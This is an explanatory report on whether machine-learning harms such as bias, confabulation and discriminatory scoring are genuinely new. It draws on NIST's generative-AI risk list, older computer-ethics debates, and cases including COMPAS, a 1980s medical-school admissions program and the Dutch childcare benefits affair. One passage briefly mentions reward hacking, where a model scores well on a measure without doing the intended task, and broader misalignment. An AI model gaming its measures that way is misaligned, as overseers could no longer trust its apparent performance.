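# Biased AI models and novel AI risks: which harms of machine learning are genuinely new

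## What counts as a biased model, a newer risk and a new harm

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts have long used such programs to score people, and critics have accused the programs of discrimination for decades. In the 2020s, another kind of machine-learning system came into everyday use: large models that write text or make images on request. These models draw different complaints: they output invented facts, some users grow emotionally dependent on them, they learn bad behavior in training, and they make some crimes easier to commit. Whether any of this is new depends on the definition of "new", and people use several. "Harm" is also harder to define than it seems.

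### Two ways to build a model

A task-specific system predicts one defined outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a released prisoner will reoffend. To build one, a lender gathers records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income, existing debts and years at the present address, and a label, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a single number z, and turns z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training starts with arbitrary weights. The program compares its probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights to lower a penalty, which for each past borrower is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A new applicant whose inputs give z = −1.4 gets a default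 probability of about 20 percent, so a lender that refuses everyone above 15 percent would refuse this applicant.

Larger systems replace the single weighted sum with a neural network, which chains together many such sums. People still choose the outcome, the records, the inputs and the cut-off, and bias can enter through any of these choices. The lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to. The outcome is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, as health spending is for health need. Even if the lender leaves race out of the inputs, a postcode may carry much of the same information.

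Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and then they or their customers adapt it to many uses. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are the main example. Training starts with an enormous collection of text, which the developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The penalty is the same as the lender's, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. Developers then adjust the weights again in post-training, using examples of good answers and scores for the answers that raters or automatic checks prefer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, describes post-training as a growing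 source of improvements in capability. A business that buys access can then add its own instructions and documents, or connect the model to software tools. People call a model an AI agent when it acts through such tools over many steps with little supervision.

A lender's model and a language model use more similar arithmetic than their reputations suggest, but their labels record different things. The lender's label is a fact about the world that somebody chose to record, while the language model's label is just the next token somebody wrote. The first stage of a language model's training penalizes unlikely sentences, whether or not they are true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), treats confabulation, the confident statement of false content, as a natural result of this design.

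The lender also knows what its model is for. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) starts from the problem that fairness depends on context, but developers often release a general-purpose model before anyone knows the context. The kinds of harm also differ. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) rates five classes of AI system against a list of harms and finds task-specific systems largely free of relational harms, which arise from a person's dealings with software that converses. Chatbots that run on language models are the only class with a strong link to every harm on the list. These are ratings, not counts of cases, but a credit-scoring model doesn't converse with borrowers, so relational harm is unlikely to arise from it.

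The two kinds can easily overlap. An employer who asks a language model to grade job applications from one to ten is using a general-purpose model for a specific task, and may get the faults of both kinds.

### Harm, risk and the baseline

A harm leaves someone worse off, and a risk is the possibility of a harm. NIST's definition of risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, so an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both rank high. Some classifications cover harm and risk together. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes one by Hoffman and Frase, which sorts each harm by its domain, such as physical safety or privacy, and by whether anyone has suffered it yet.

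Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in the errors it makes about them, that disadvantages some of them. Disadvantage implies a comparison, whether with other people or with another time. NIST observes in a footnote to its guide that "the notion of harm presumes some baseline scenario" that the harmful factor makes worse, and that people can reasonably disagree about which baseline to use when there is a disparity between groups.

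The same model can be an improvement, an injustice or an avoidable loss, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lender's human staff wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from group A and 20 of every 100 from group B. The lender then brings in a model that wrongly refuses 4 and 12. Compared with the old practice, both groups gain, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. Compared with group A, though, creditworthy applicants from group B used to be twice as likely to be wrongly refused and are now three times as likely. Suppose also that the lender could have built, at the same cost, a model that wrongly refuses 5 in each group. Then 7 in every 100 creditworthy applicants from group B go without a loan because of a choice the lender made. Further measurement will not settle which comparison to use.

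NIST dealt with the problem by highlighting cases in its guide where someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all, because the harm in those cases is beyond argument. One example is a language model that works poorly in some languages but whose owner trusts it to work equally well in all of them. Comparing outcomes with having no AI system is a cautious but narrow baseline. By that standard, nobody in the lending example was harmed, yet most complaints of discrimination compare one group with another, or the actual system with a fairer one that was feasible.

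The same comparison applies to dangerous uses. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. When NIST wrote its guide, recent studies had found that language models gave people trying to make biological weapons little more help than a search engine. Those studies tested the models of the time, and such comparisons become outdated as models improve.

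### Twelve risks on one list

NIST's July 2024 guide, which contains this footnote, centres on a list of twelve risks. NIST calls them "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video. The right-hand column below gives any comparison with earlier technology in each entry.

| Risk | What it covers | Comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Knowledge or design help for weapons | "Eased access" |
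| Confabulation | Confident false content | None |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice to self-harm | "Eased production" |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data | None |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy computing | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance, over-uniform output | "Amplification and exacerbation" |
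| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement | None |
| Information integrity | False and misleading content at scale | "Lowered barrier" |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the models | "Lowered barriers" |
| Intellectual property | Copying without permission | "Eased production" |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children and of unwilling adults | "Eased production" |
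| Value chain and component integration | Parts and data that nobody can trace | An existing risk, "exacerbated" |

NIST does not mark which of the twelve risks are unique and which are merely worse than before. Its wording suggests that six are old activities that have become easier, and that two, including bias, are old problems that have grown. It makes no comparison for the other four, but that does not amount to calling them unique, since companies leaked personal data and ran up large electricity bills well before 2024. A footnote sorts the risks by source rather than novelty, into malfunction, misuse by people and effects on society at large, and data privacy falls under all three.

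NIST also left out speculative risks, listing only those with empirical evidence at the time of writing. This rule is sensible for a practical guide, but it skews the list as a survey of new risks, because the newer a risk is, the less evidence people will have gathered about it. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, has no entry of its own. Neither does misalignment more broadly, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

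Politics partly determines what stays on such a list. The guide is a companion to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove that framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still lists the 2024 guide. If the instruction also applies to the guide, the entries on false information, bias and the environment are the most likely to be rewritten, regardless of the evidence.

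Other researchers have tried to do the sorting that NIST did not. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a classification of twelve broad harms and 47 narrower ones from social media posts about AI. It lists algorithmic bias and media manipulation among the platform harms that AI tools are making worse, and hallucinations, the risks of autonomous agents and copyright infringement as unique to new ways of training and deploying models. Since people infringed copyright long before anyone trained a model, calling it unique makes sense only if the word refers to how the copying happens and not to what a writer loses when a book is copied. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports a different division, between risks that advanced systems pose in their own right and harms by people that AI enables or aggravates. Under that division, a forged video counts as an old kind of human wrong even when it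 is made with new software.

Claims that a technology's risks are new tend to recur. In the 1980s, philosophers argued about whether the problems computers raised were new. In 2023, NIST's framework described the risks of AI in general, including scoring models, as "in many ways unique" compared with those of ordinary software. A separate list of risks for generative AI followed a year later.

### The older dispute about computers

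Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, argued that computers are special because of their logical malleability, meaning that people can shape them to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep giving people new things to do, and when no policy covers these, or the existing one seems inadequate, there is what Moor called a policy vacuum. Stealing an office computer doesn't create one, because everyone knows what theft is, but copying a program did, at least in 1985. Moor added that a conceptual muddle often lies beneath a policy vacuum. Before lawmakers can protect a program, they have to decide what a program is, and their answer partly determines facts such as whether two programs count as the same one.

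Moor also argued from the fact that most of what a computer does is invisible. A dishonest programmer can use this to hide a theft. A programmer's values can also enter a program unnoticed. American Airlines' reservation service, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better one was available, and a rival airline sued. The program was literally biased, though the injured party was a company. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, the operators had trained on a simulator that included malfunctions that set off other malfunctions, but no independent malfunctions at the same time. The real accident involved simultaneous independent malfunctions. The simulator's programmers had not meant to build in the assumption that these wouldn't happen. Some calculations are also too long for any human to check, even when the program itself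 is perfectly clear.

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) accepted Moor's claim that computers create policy vacuums but drew a more conservative conclusion. On her account, the ethical issues around computers are new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve something familiar, such as privacy, harm or responsibility, but the technology makes the familiar norms hard to apply. Her main illustration is the ownership of software. A large body of law on patents, copyright and trade secrets existed when the first programs appeared, but nothing with the characteristics of a program had existed before. A program could be seen as the expression of an idea, which copyright protects, as a process for changing the inside of a machine, which might earn a patent, or as a series of mental steps that a person could in principle think through, which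 nobody can own. Johnson argues that there was no ready-made right answer. By deciding that copyright applied, and later that patents covered some programs, the authorities in effect made software the kind of thing it now is.

That story is evidence against what Johnson calls the traditionalist account, in which people extend existing norms to the new case. She grants that people do this and mostly should, since it makes use of experience. But the extension is never mechanical, and anyone who insists on it assumes that existing arrangements are ideal. Many early programmers saw that software could be available to everyone, because copying it takes nothing away from the original holder, and a strict extension of property law ruled that out.

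Johnson also distinguishes what a technology makes possible from what it only makes easier. Launching a computer virus was inconceivable before computers. Clerks could already record every sale on paper, but this was slow and expensive until computers made it effortless.

Maner (1996) sets a stricter standard in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*. Maner counts a problem as unique if computing is primarily and essentially involved in it, if it exploits some unique property of computers, and if it would not have arisen without them. A weaker version requires only that the problem would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form. The evidence that a problem is unique is the lack of a satisfactory analogy, which would have to involve a machine other than a computer and let moral intuitions carry over readily from one case to the other.

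Maner's first example is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on September 19, 1989. It stored the number of days since the start of 1900 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, and that day the count reached 32,768. A mechanical adding machine can overflow in the same way, but Maner replies that an adding machine is a primitive computer. A car's odometer also overflows and rolls back to zero, but the engine and brakes go on working. He concludes that the problem is unique because no other machine fails so completely over so little. The weakness of his test is that it depends entirely on which analogies count as "satisfactory". A blown main fuse can also stop a hospital, and someone who finds that analogy satisfactory will not consider the case unique.

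In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) call Maner's position the radical approach. It holds that computers raise absolutely unique issues that need a field of their own. They object that none of his cases is uncontroversially unique, and that the claim that unique cases will turn up eventually can never be proved wrong. Even a unique problem would not show the need for a separate discipline, since an existing theory might be extended to cover it. They call Johnson's position the conservative approach and object that its species metaphor leaves unclear how new the issues are. A new species may differ from its ancestor by a spot on the wing or in almost every respect, and Johnson does not say in advance which to expect.

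Floridi and Sanders prefer the "innovative approach", which uses problems raised by computing to revise ethical theory. Their version, information ethics, extends moral concern to every "information object", living or not, and counts damage to the world's information as an evil in itself. They concede that this is not immediately useful for solving particular problems, and it offers little help to someone who has lost a job because of a bad score. They also conclude, more modestly and more usefully for this report, that a problem can be novel enough to be hard to handle with the usual tools without being unique.

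Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, compared the two literatures and found much continuity in their topics. One list from the 1980s covered privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility, and a good part of NIST's twelve risks would still fit under those headings.

### Five senses of "new"

Moor, Johnson and Maner largely agree about what computers can do, but they disagree about which feature of a case should count as new. *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner's revised version of the 1996 paper, describes a programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts into his own and collects $6,000 a year. Maner thinks this is close to a new kind of stealing, because the arithmetic costs nothing and no victim loses anything worth noticing. Moor describes a nearly identical case, with fractions of a cent left over from rounding, and calls it ordinary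 stealing that is very hard to detect. Moor focuses on the injury and the difficulty of proof, while Maner focuses on the cause and the scale.

A harm may be new in its injury, its cause, its scale, the difficulty of proving it, or the lack of a legal rule for it. These distinctions are this report's own, though each has a source in the old dispute.

A harm is new in its *injury* if nobody could have suffered that loss before. If the loss can be fully described without mentioning the machine, as in "she did not get the job" or "his neighbours think he is a thief", the injury is old. Johnson would expect this to be true in nearly every case, because on her view ethical issues always concern familiar human interests.

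Newness of *cause* is Maner's criterion: the way the harm comes about has no satisfactory analogy, though the loss itself may be familiar. Newness of *scale* covers number, speed and cost per case, and corresponds to Johnson's possibilities that a technology makes easier but does not create. Maner refused special status to problems that computers merely aggravate, but his example of the half-cent theft suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain, since the theft is worthwhile only because the calculation costs so little.

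The fourth sense of "new" is difficulty of *proof*, which comes from Moor's idea of invisibility. The injured person may be unable to find out what happened, or to show it to a court. The last sense is a missing *rule*, which comes from his idea of a policy vacuum. In a common intermediate case, as with software, many rules exist but nobody can say which one applies.

Whether a harm is new, like whether something counts as a harm, depends on the baseline. A harm may be new compared with those caused by human clerks but not with those caused by scoring models. An old harm can also ruin a life as thoroughly as a new one, so newness does not measure severity.

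### A refused loan and a false conviction

Suppose a woman applies for a loan that she would repay. The lender's scoring model puts her risk of default above the cut-off, mainly because of her postcode, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The lender rejects her application with a form letter.

When a lender turns a woman away because of the weight a model puts on her postcode, the injury is old. Lenders turned away people like her long before they owned computers. The cause is nearly as old. A clerk with a printed card could add points for income and deduct points for certain streets. Maner might reject this analogy because a card is hardly a machine, but the same moral intuitions apply. The difference is that somebody decided how many points each street should lose, whereas the weight on her postcode was calculated from old records, and perhaps no one at the lender has ever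 looked at it.

The larger change is in scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to one desk, and an applicant can try another branch. A lender's model is used at every branch. If rival lenders buy the same model or a similar one, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture, they will all refuse the same applicant.

The applicant sees only a letter, and the weight on her postcode is the kind of hidden value Moor had in mind. But an investigator with access to the model can test for bias by changing only the postcode and running the application again, which nobody can do with a loan officer. The obstacle is getting access. There is no policy vacuum, because American law already has two ideas that fit: disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, and disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that burdens a protected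 group more and lacks sufficient justification. Lawyers can argue about how far either one reaches.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local accountant. It answers that he served two years in prison for embezzlement, and gives a court and a date. None of this is true, and the story doesn't appear in any existing text. The person who asked goes to a different accountant.

Gossip has long caused the kind of injury he suffered, but the cause here is harder to match. When a newspaper falsely reports a conviction, a reporter lied, was careless, or confused two people of the same name, and one can ask which. The model produced this sentence because it was a likely run of words; nobody believed it, meant it, or copied it from a mistaken source. Perhaps the nearest machine is a faulty breathalyser, which can also incriminate a particular innocent person without malice. Some intuitions carry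 over, such as that whoever sells the device should answer for it. But a breathalyser measures one quantity, and a technician can calibrate it against a known sample. A chatbot answers questions about anything, so it can't be calibrated that way. By Maner's standard the cause is new, or very close to it.

The difference in scale is not clear-cut. A newspaper gives all its readers the same false story, while the chatbot gave this one to a single person and might answer the next person correctly, so the falsehood may reach fewer people than a printed one. But the same model can produce such sentences about anyone whose name a user types in, at no cost and without an editor checking them.

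At first, the accountant has the hardest case to prove. He may never learn why the client left. If he does and asks the chatbot the same question, it may give a different answer, so his case depends on whether the client kept a copy of the answer she got. With that copy, he can easily show that the answer was false, because there was no trial.

Defamation law already covers false statements that damage a reputation, but liability usually depends on what the publisher knew or should have known. Here a court would face confusion similar to that over software, because it would have to decide whether the company published a statement about the accountant, sold a defective product, or supplied a tool that the questioner used to produce her own text.

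## The view that AI repeats old harms

Many critics of AI would consider a woman refused a loan because of her postcode its typical victim. Institutions have always treated some people worse than others, these critics argue, and most of the damage AI does comes from institutions doing the same thing with software. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, who studies the labor behind AI systems, make this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. Their list of existing dangers includes wrongful arrests and "routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care". Programs that manage workers, they write, subject them to "run-of-the-mill wage theft". Landlords, police forces and employers did all of this long before they had the software. On this account, language models also repeat old harms, because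 they reproduce the bigotry in text that people wrote. Bender and Hanna want policymakers to study the harm that comes from "delegating authority to automated systems", which they say falls on the poor and on Black and Indigenous families. They regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from that harm. They also deny that language models can reason. That claim has held up poorly, but their argument about injustice never depended on it, because a landlord can use a program to turn people away unfairly whether or not the program can reason.

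Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) offer a more careful version of this view in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*. They study social harm, a field that grew out of criminology and covers the damage institutions do, whether or not it is illegal. In their view, algorithms "may not alter what harms arise" but do change how they arise, how far they spread and "on whom they fall".

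The clearest case offered for this view is MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in October 2013 to review unemployment claims and detect fraud. To save money, the state used it to replace an old mainframe and 400 employees. MiDAS denied claims at a 13 percent higher rate than the manual process had and found fraud in twice as many cases. An estimated 85 percent of those fraud findings were false. The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages to recover benefits that people had been entitled to, and some of them lost their homes or went bankrupt. A careless clerk in 1975 could have caused the same losses by wrongly accusing a claimant, but a mistake in the design of MiDAS affected everyone who applied.

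The view extends to general-purpose models. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers on the harms of such models and sorted them into 14 categories. They write that these harms have much in common with those of earlier AI and of data-intensive technology in general, and that AI is making entrenched inequalities worse. They also expect some new problems.

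### An admissions program from the 1970s

The best historical evidence for the view comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, wrote a program to reduce the work of deciding which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that Franglen studied how the selection panel chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

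Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident. In *A racist episode* (2020), he recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing questions about sex and ethnicity on an administrator's screen. He asked the administrator to enter the candidate as a white man, and the score was 19. When the same candidate was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the candidate would have been offered an interview as a white man but not as a non-white woman. When Franglen came in, Collier told him that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

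Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced British law on race discrimination. The commission found the school guilty. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down. In an answer published in Hansard, the record of Parliament, a government minister confirmed that the school had accepted the findings and changed its procedures (*St George's Medical School*, 1988).

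Franglen tuned his program by hand to match the panel's past decisions, as training now fits a model to labels. Lowry and Macpherson concluded, as critics still do, that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Their editorial appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, under the title "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem".

Medical schools without any such scandal were hardly better. St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools did, and 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to the country's 28 medical schools. The Independent reported that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly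 less likely to get a place at 12 of the 28, although discrimination had declined since 1986.

The one change the program made helped the victims, because it let Collier quantify the prejudice in a few minutes. But it took years for this to happen. A senior committee had reviewed the program and found nothing wrong, and when the same administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

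### Fairness in tests, 1966 to 1976

The mathematics of fairness is older still. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people began to ask whether college-entrance and hiring tests discriminated against Black candidates. A test is a simple scoring model, with questions as inputs and a score that is usually a weighted sum of the answers.

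In the late 1960s the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if the grades it predicts for that group are consistently too low. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little bias of this kind. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this missed the effect of selection, and proposed that the number of people a college selects from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Two years later Nancy Cole proposed that candidates who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. Computer scientists proposed the same criterion in 2016 and called it "equality of opportunity". Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, a rule under which the people selected from each group go on to succeed at the same rate. This rule is now called predictive parity and became central to the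 dispute over COMPAS, described below.

Researchers also learned early that a test usually cannot meet every fairness criterion at once. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated several criteria as correlations. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later success, as in his graph, and that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with success. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, under which the group may be related to scores only through success itself, requires 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5). A test can satisfy all three only if it predicts success perfectly or the groups succeed equally often. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained the competing models in nontechnical language for the Educational Testing Service, which employed Cleary.

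Hutchinson and Mitchell found that work on quantitative definitions of fairness more or less stopped after a journal devoted a whole issue to the subject in 1976. Several of the researchers had concluded that each criterion contains a judgment about what people deserve, which no statistic can supply. Even so, in 1981 the federal employment service began ranking job applicants against others of their own ethnic group, with no public debate. Congress banned the method in 1991.

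### The COMPAS reoffending score

In 2016 the American news organization ProPublica restarted the argument, apparently without much memory of the earlier one on either side. Its target was COMPAS, a commercial product from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records, and checked who was arrested for a new offense within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk. Their error tables cover 7,214 people, and give these results for the two largest groups:

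| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article for general readers, stressed the last two rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

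Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company bases its defense on the second row, which shows that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. That likelihood is what a judge who sees a flag wants to know. Both sides had their figures right, but they applied different rules. Northpointe used Linn's rule from 1973, while ProPublica relied on something close to Cole's, extended to cover both kinds of error.

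### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's standard rules out ProPublica's whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is one line of algebra with four quantities, each measured within a single group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision: the share of flagged people who reoffend.
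- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people flagged by mistake. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend makes N cancel, and leaves

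FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, everything on the right is equal except the first factor, so their false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, with 1,000 people in each:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 180 |
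| Flagged by mistake | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. A developer could aim for equal error rates, say an FNR of 40 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups. The score then flags 300 people correctly and 100 by mistake in the first group, for a precision of 75 percent. In the second group it flags 180 correctly and 140 by mistake, for a precision of 56 percent, so a judge who treats all flags alike is too harsh on that group.

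Equal base rates or a perfect predictor would remove the conflict, but criminal justice has neither. Chouldechova also calculated the effect of the imbalance when a flag brings a heavier penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would receive an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants who didn't, based on ProPublica's figures.

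This algebra applies to a judge's hunches or a parole board's checklist as much as to COMPAS, provided somebody counts the results. That is probably the best mathematical support for the continuity view. Software made it possible to count the results in Broward County, and the counts revealed a choice that courts had been making without noticing.

The base rates may themselves be biased, however, because ProPublica could observe only arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups passes that difference on to the judge.

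Later work has corrected some details without ending the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the reporters' data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent. Correcting it affects the precision figures but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same records to compare Hispanic defendants with others, because a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in the journal Science Advances that a formula with just two inputs, age and number of past convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, as Northpointe was by then called, objected that the study credited the risk score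 with 137 inputs when it has six. Having only six inputs makes COMPAS look even more like the printed scorecards that came before it.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they receive a written warning about the scores' limits and do not let the scores determine the sentence.

### Health spending in place of health need

A score can have equal precision and still be badly unfair if it predicts the wrong outcome. The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. The program in the study used a patient's past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much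 the patient's care would cost the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the extra care.

The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including laboratory results and diagnoses, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. The scores were fair as forecasts of spending, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but they understated Black patients' need for care. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because the program treated lower spending as a sign of better health, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients tend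 to have poorer access to care, and doctors may treat them differently once they get it.

The researchers estimated that closing the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18 to 47 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84 percent. New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told the company to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it.

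The injustice here is old. American medicine was underspending on Black patients before the program existed, and the program perpetuated the underspending by relying on that history. Yet the program was easier to fix than the habits of a thousand doctors, because changing its label required no new law and no change in anyone's attitudes. Continuity with past harms therefore doesn't imply that software is always worse than human judgment, though critics who hold the view sometimes write as if it did.

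### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A familiar injustice brought down the Dutch government. Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit, which the state pays in advance and settles later. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. It also applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who failed to document a small contribution could have to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, marriages broke up, and courts placed some children in care.

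From 2013 the authority used a risk model to decide which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and those with the highest scores went to a civil servant. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that this official was not told why the model had picked the case. One of the inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory and unlawful, because nationality does not affect whether a legal resident may receive the benefit.

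The model was only partly to blame for the affair. The accusations began years before the authority had it, and officials looking for organized fraud also singled out people by nationality without using it. The ruinous repayments came from the all-or-nothing rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The model selected the people to whom the rule would be applied, which is very nearly what Malik and colleagues say algorithms do.

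The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The state set up a scheme to compensate each affected parent with at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 over its use of nationality, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In May 2022 the government conceded that there had been institutional racism in the tax authority.

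### Whether any harm looks old under a broad enough heading

A sceptic can object that this view describes harms so broadly that almost none could count as new. A highway robbery and a fraudulent email, for example, are the same harm if both are described as "losing money". Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) note in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that writers on algorithmic harm who define it at all usually follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests. People's interests predate computers, so on that definition hardly any invention could produce a new kind of harm. The same objection applies to Johnson's account of new species within an old genus.

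This objection applies especially to Malik and colleagues. Scholars of social harm deliberately use a wide category to include damage that criminal law ignores, so it is unsurprising that algorithms add nothing to it. Malik and colleagues are also less firm in the article than in their slogan, and allow at one point that technologies may affect the kinds of harm that arise.

A better defense is that putting a harm under an existing heading makes existing remedies available. The heading "racial discrimination" comes with a list of things a victim has to show, an agency that can investigate, and somebody who must stop or pay. Parliament wrote the Race Relations Act of 1976 with human employers, landlords and teachers in mind, but the Commission for Racial Equality could apply it to St George's without first working out a theory of biased software. If the commission had regarded the program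 as a new kind of harm, the applicants would have had to wait for Parliament to pass a new law.

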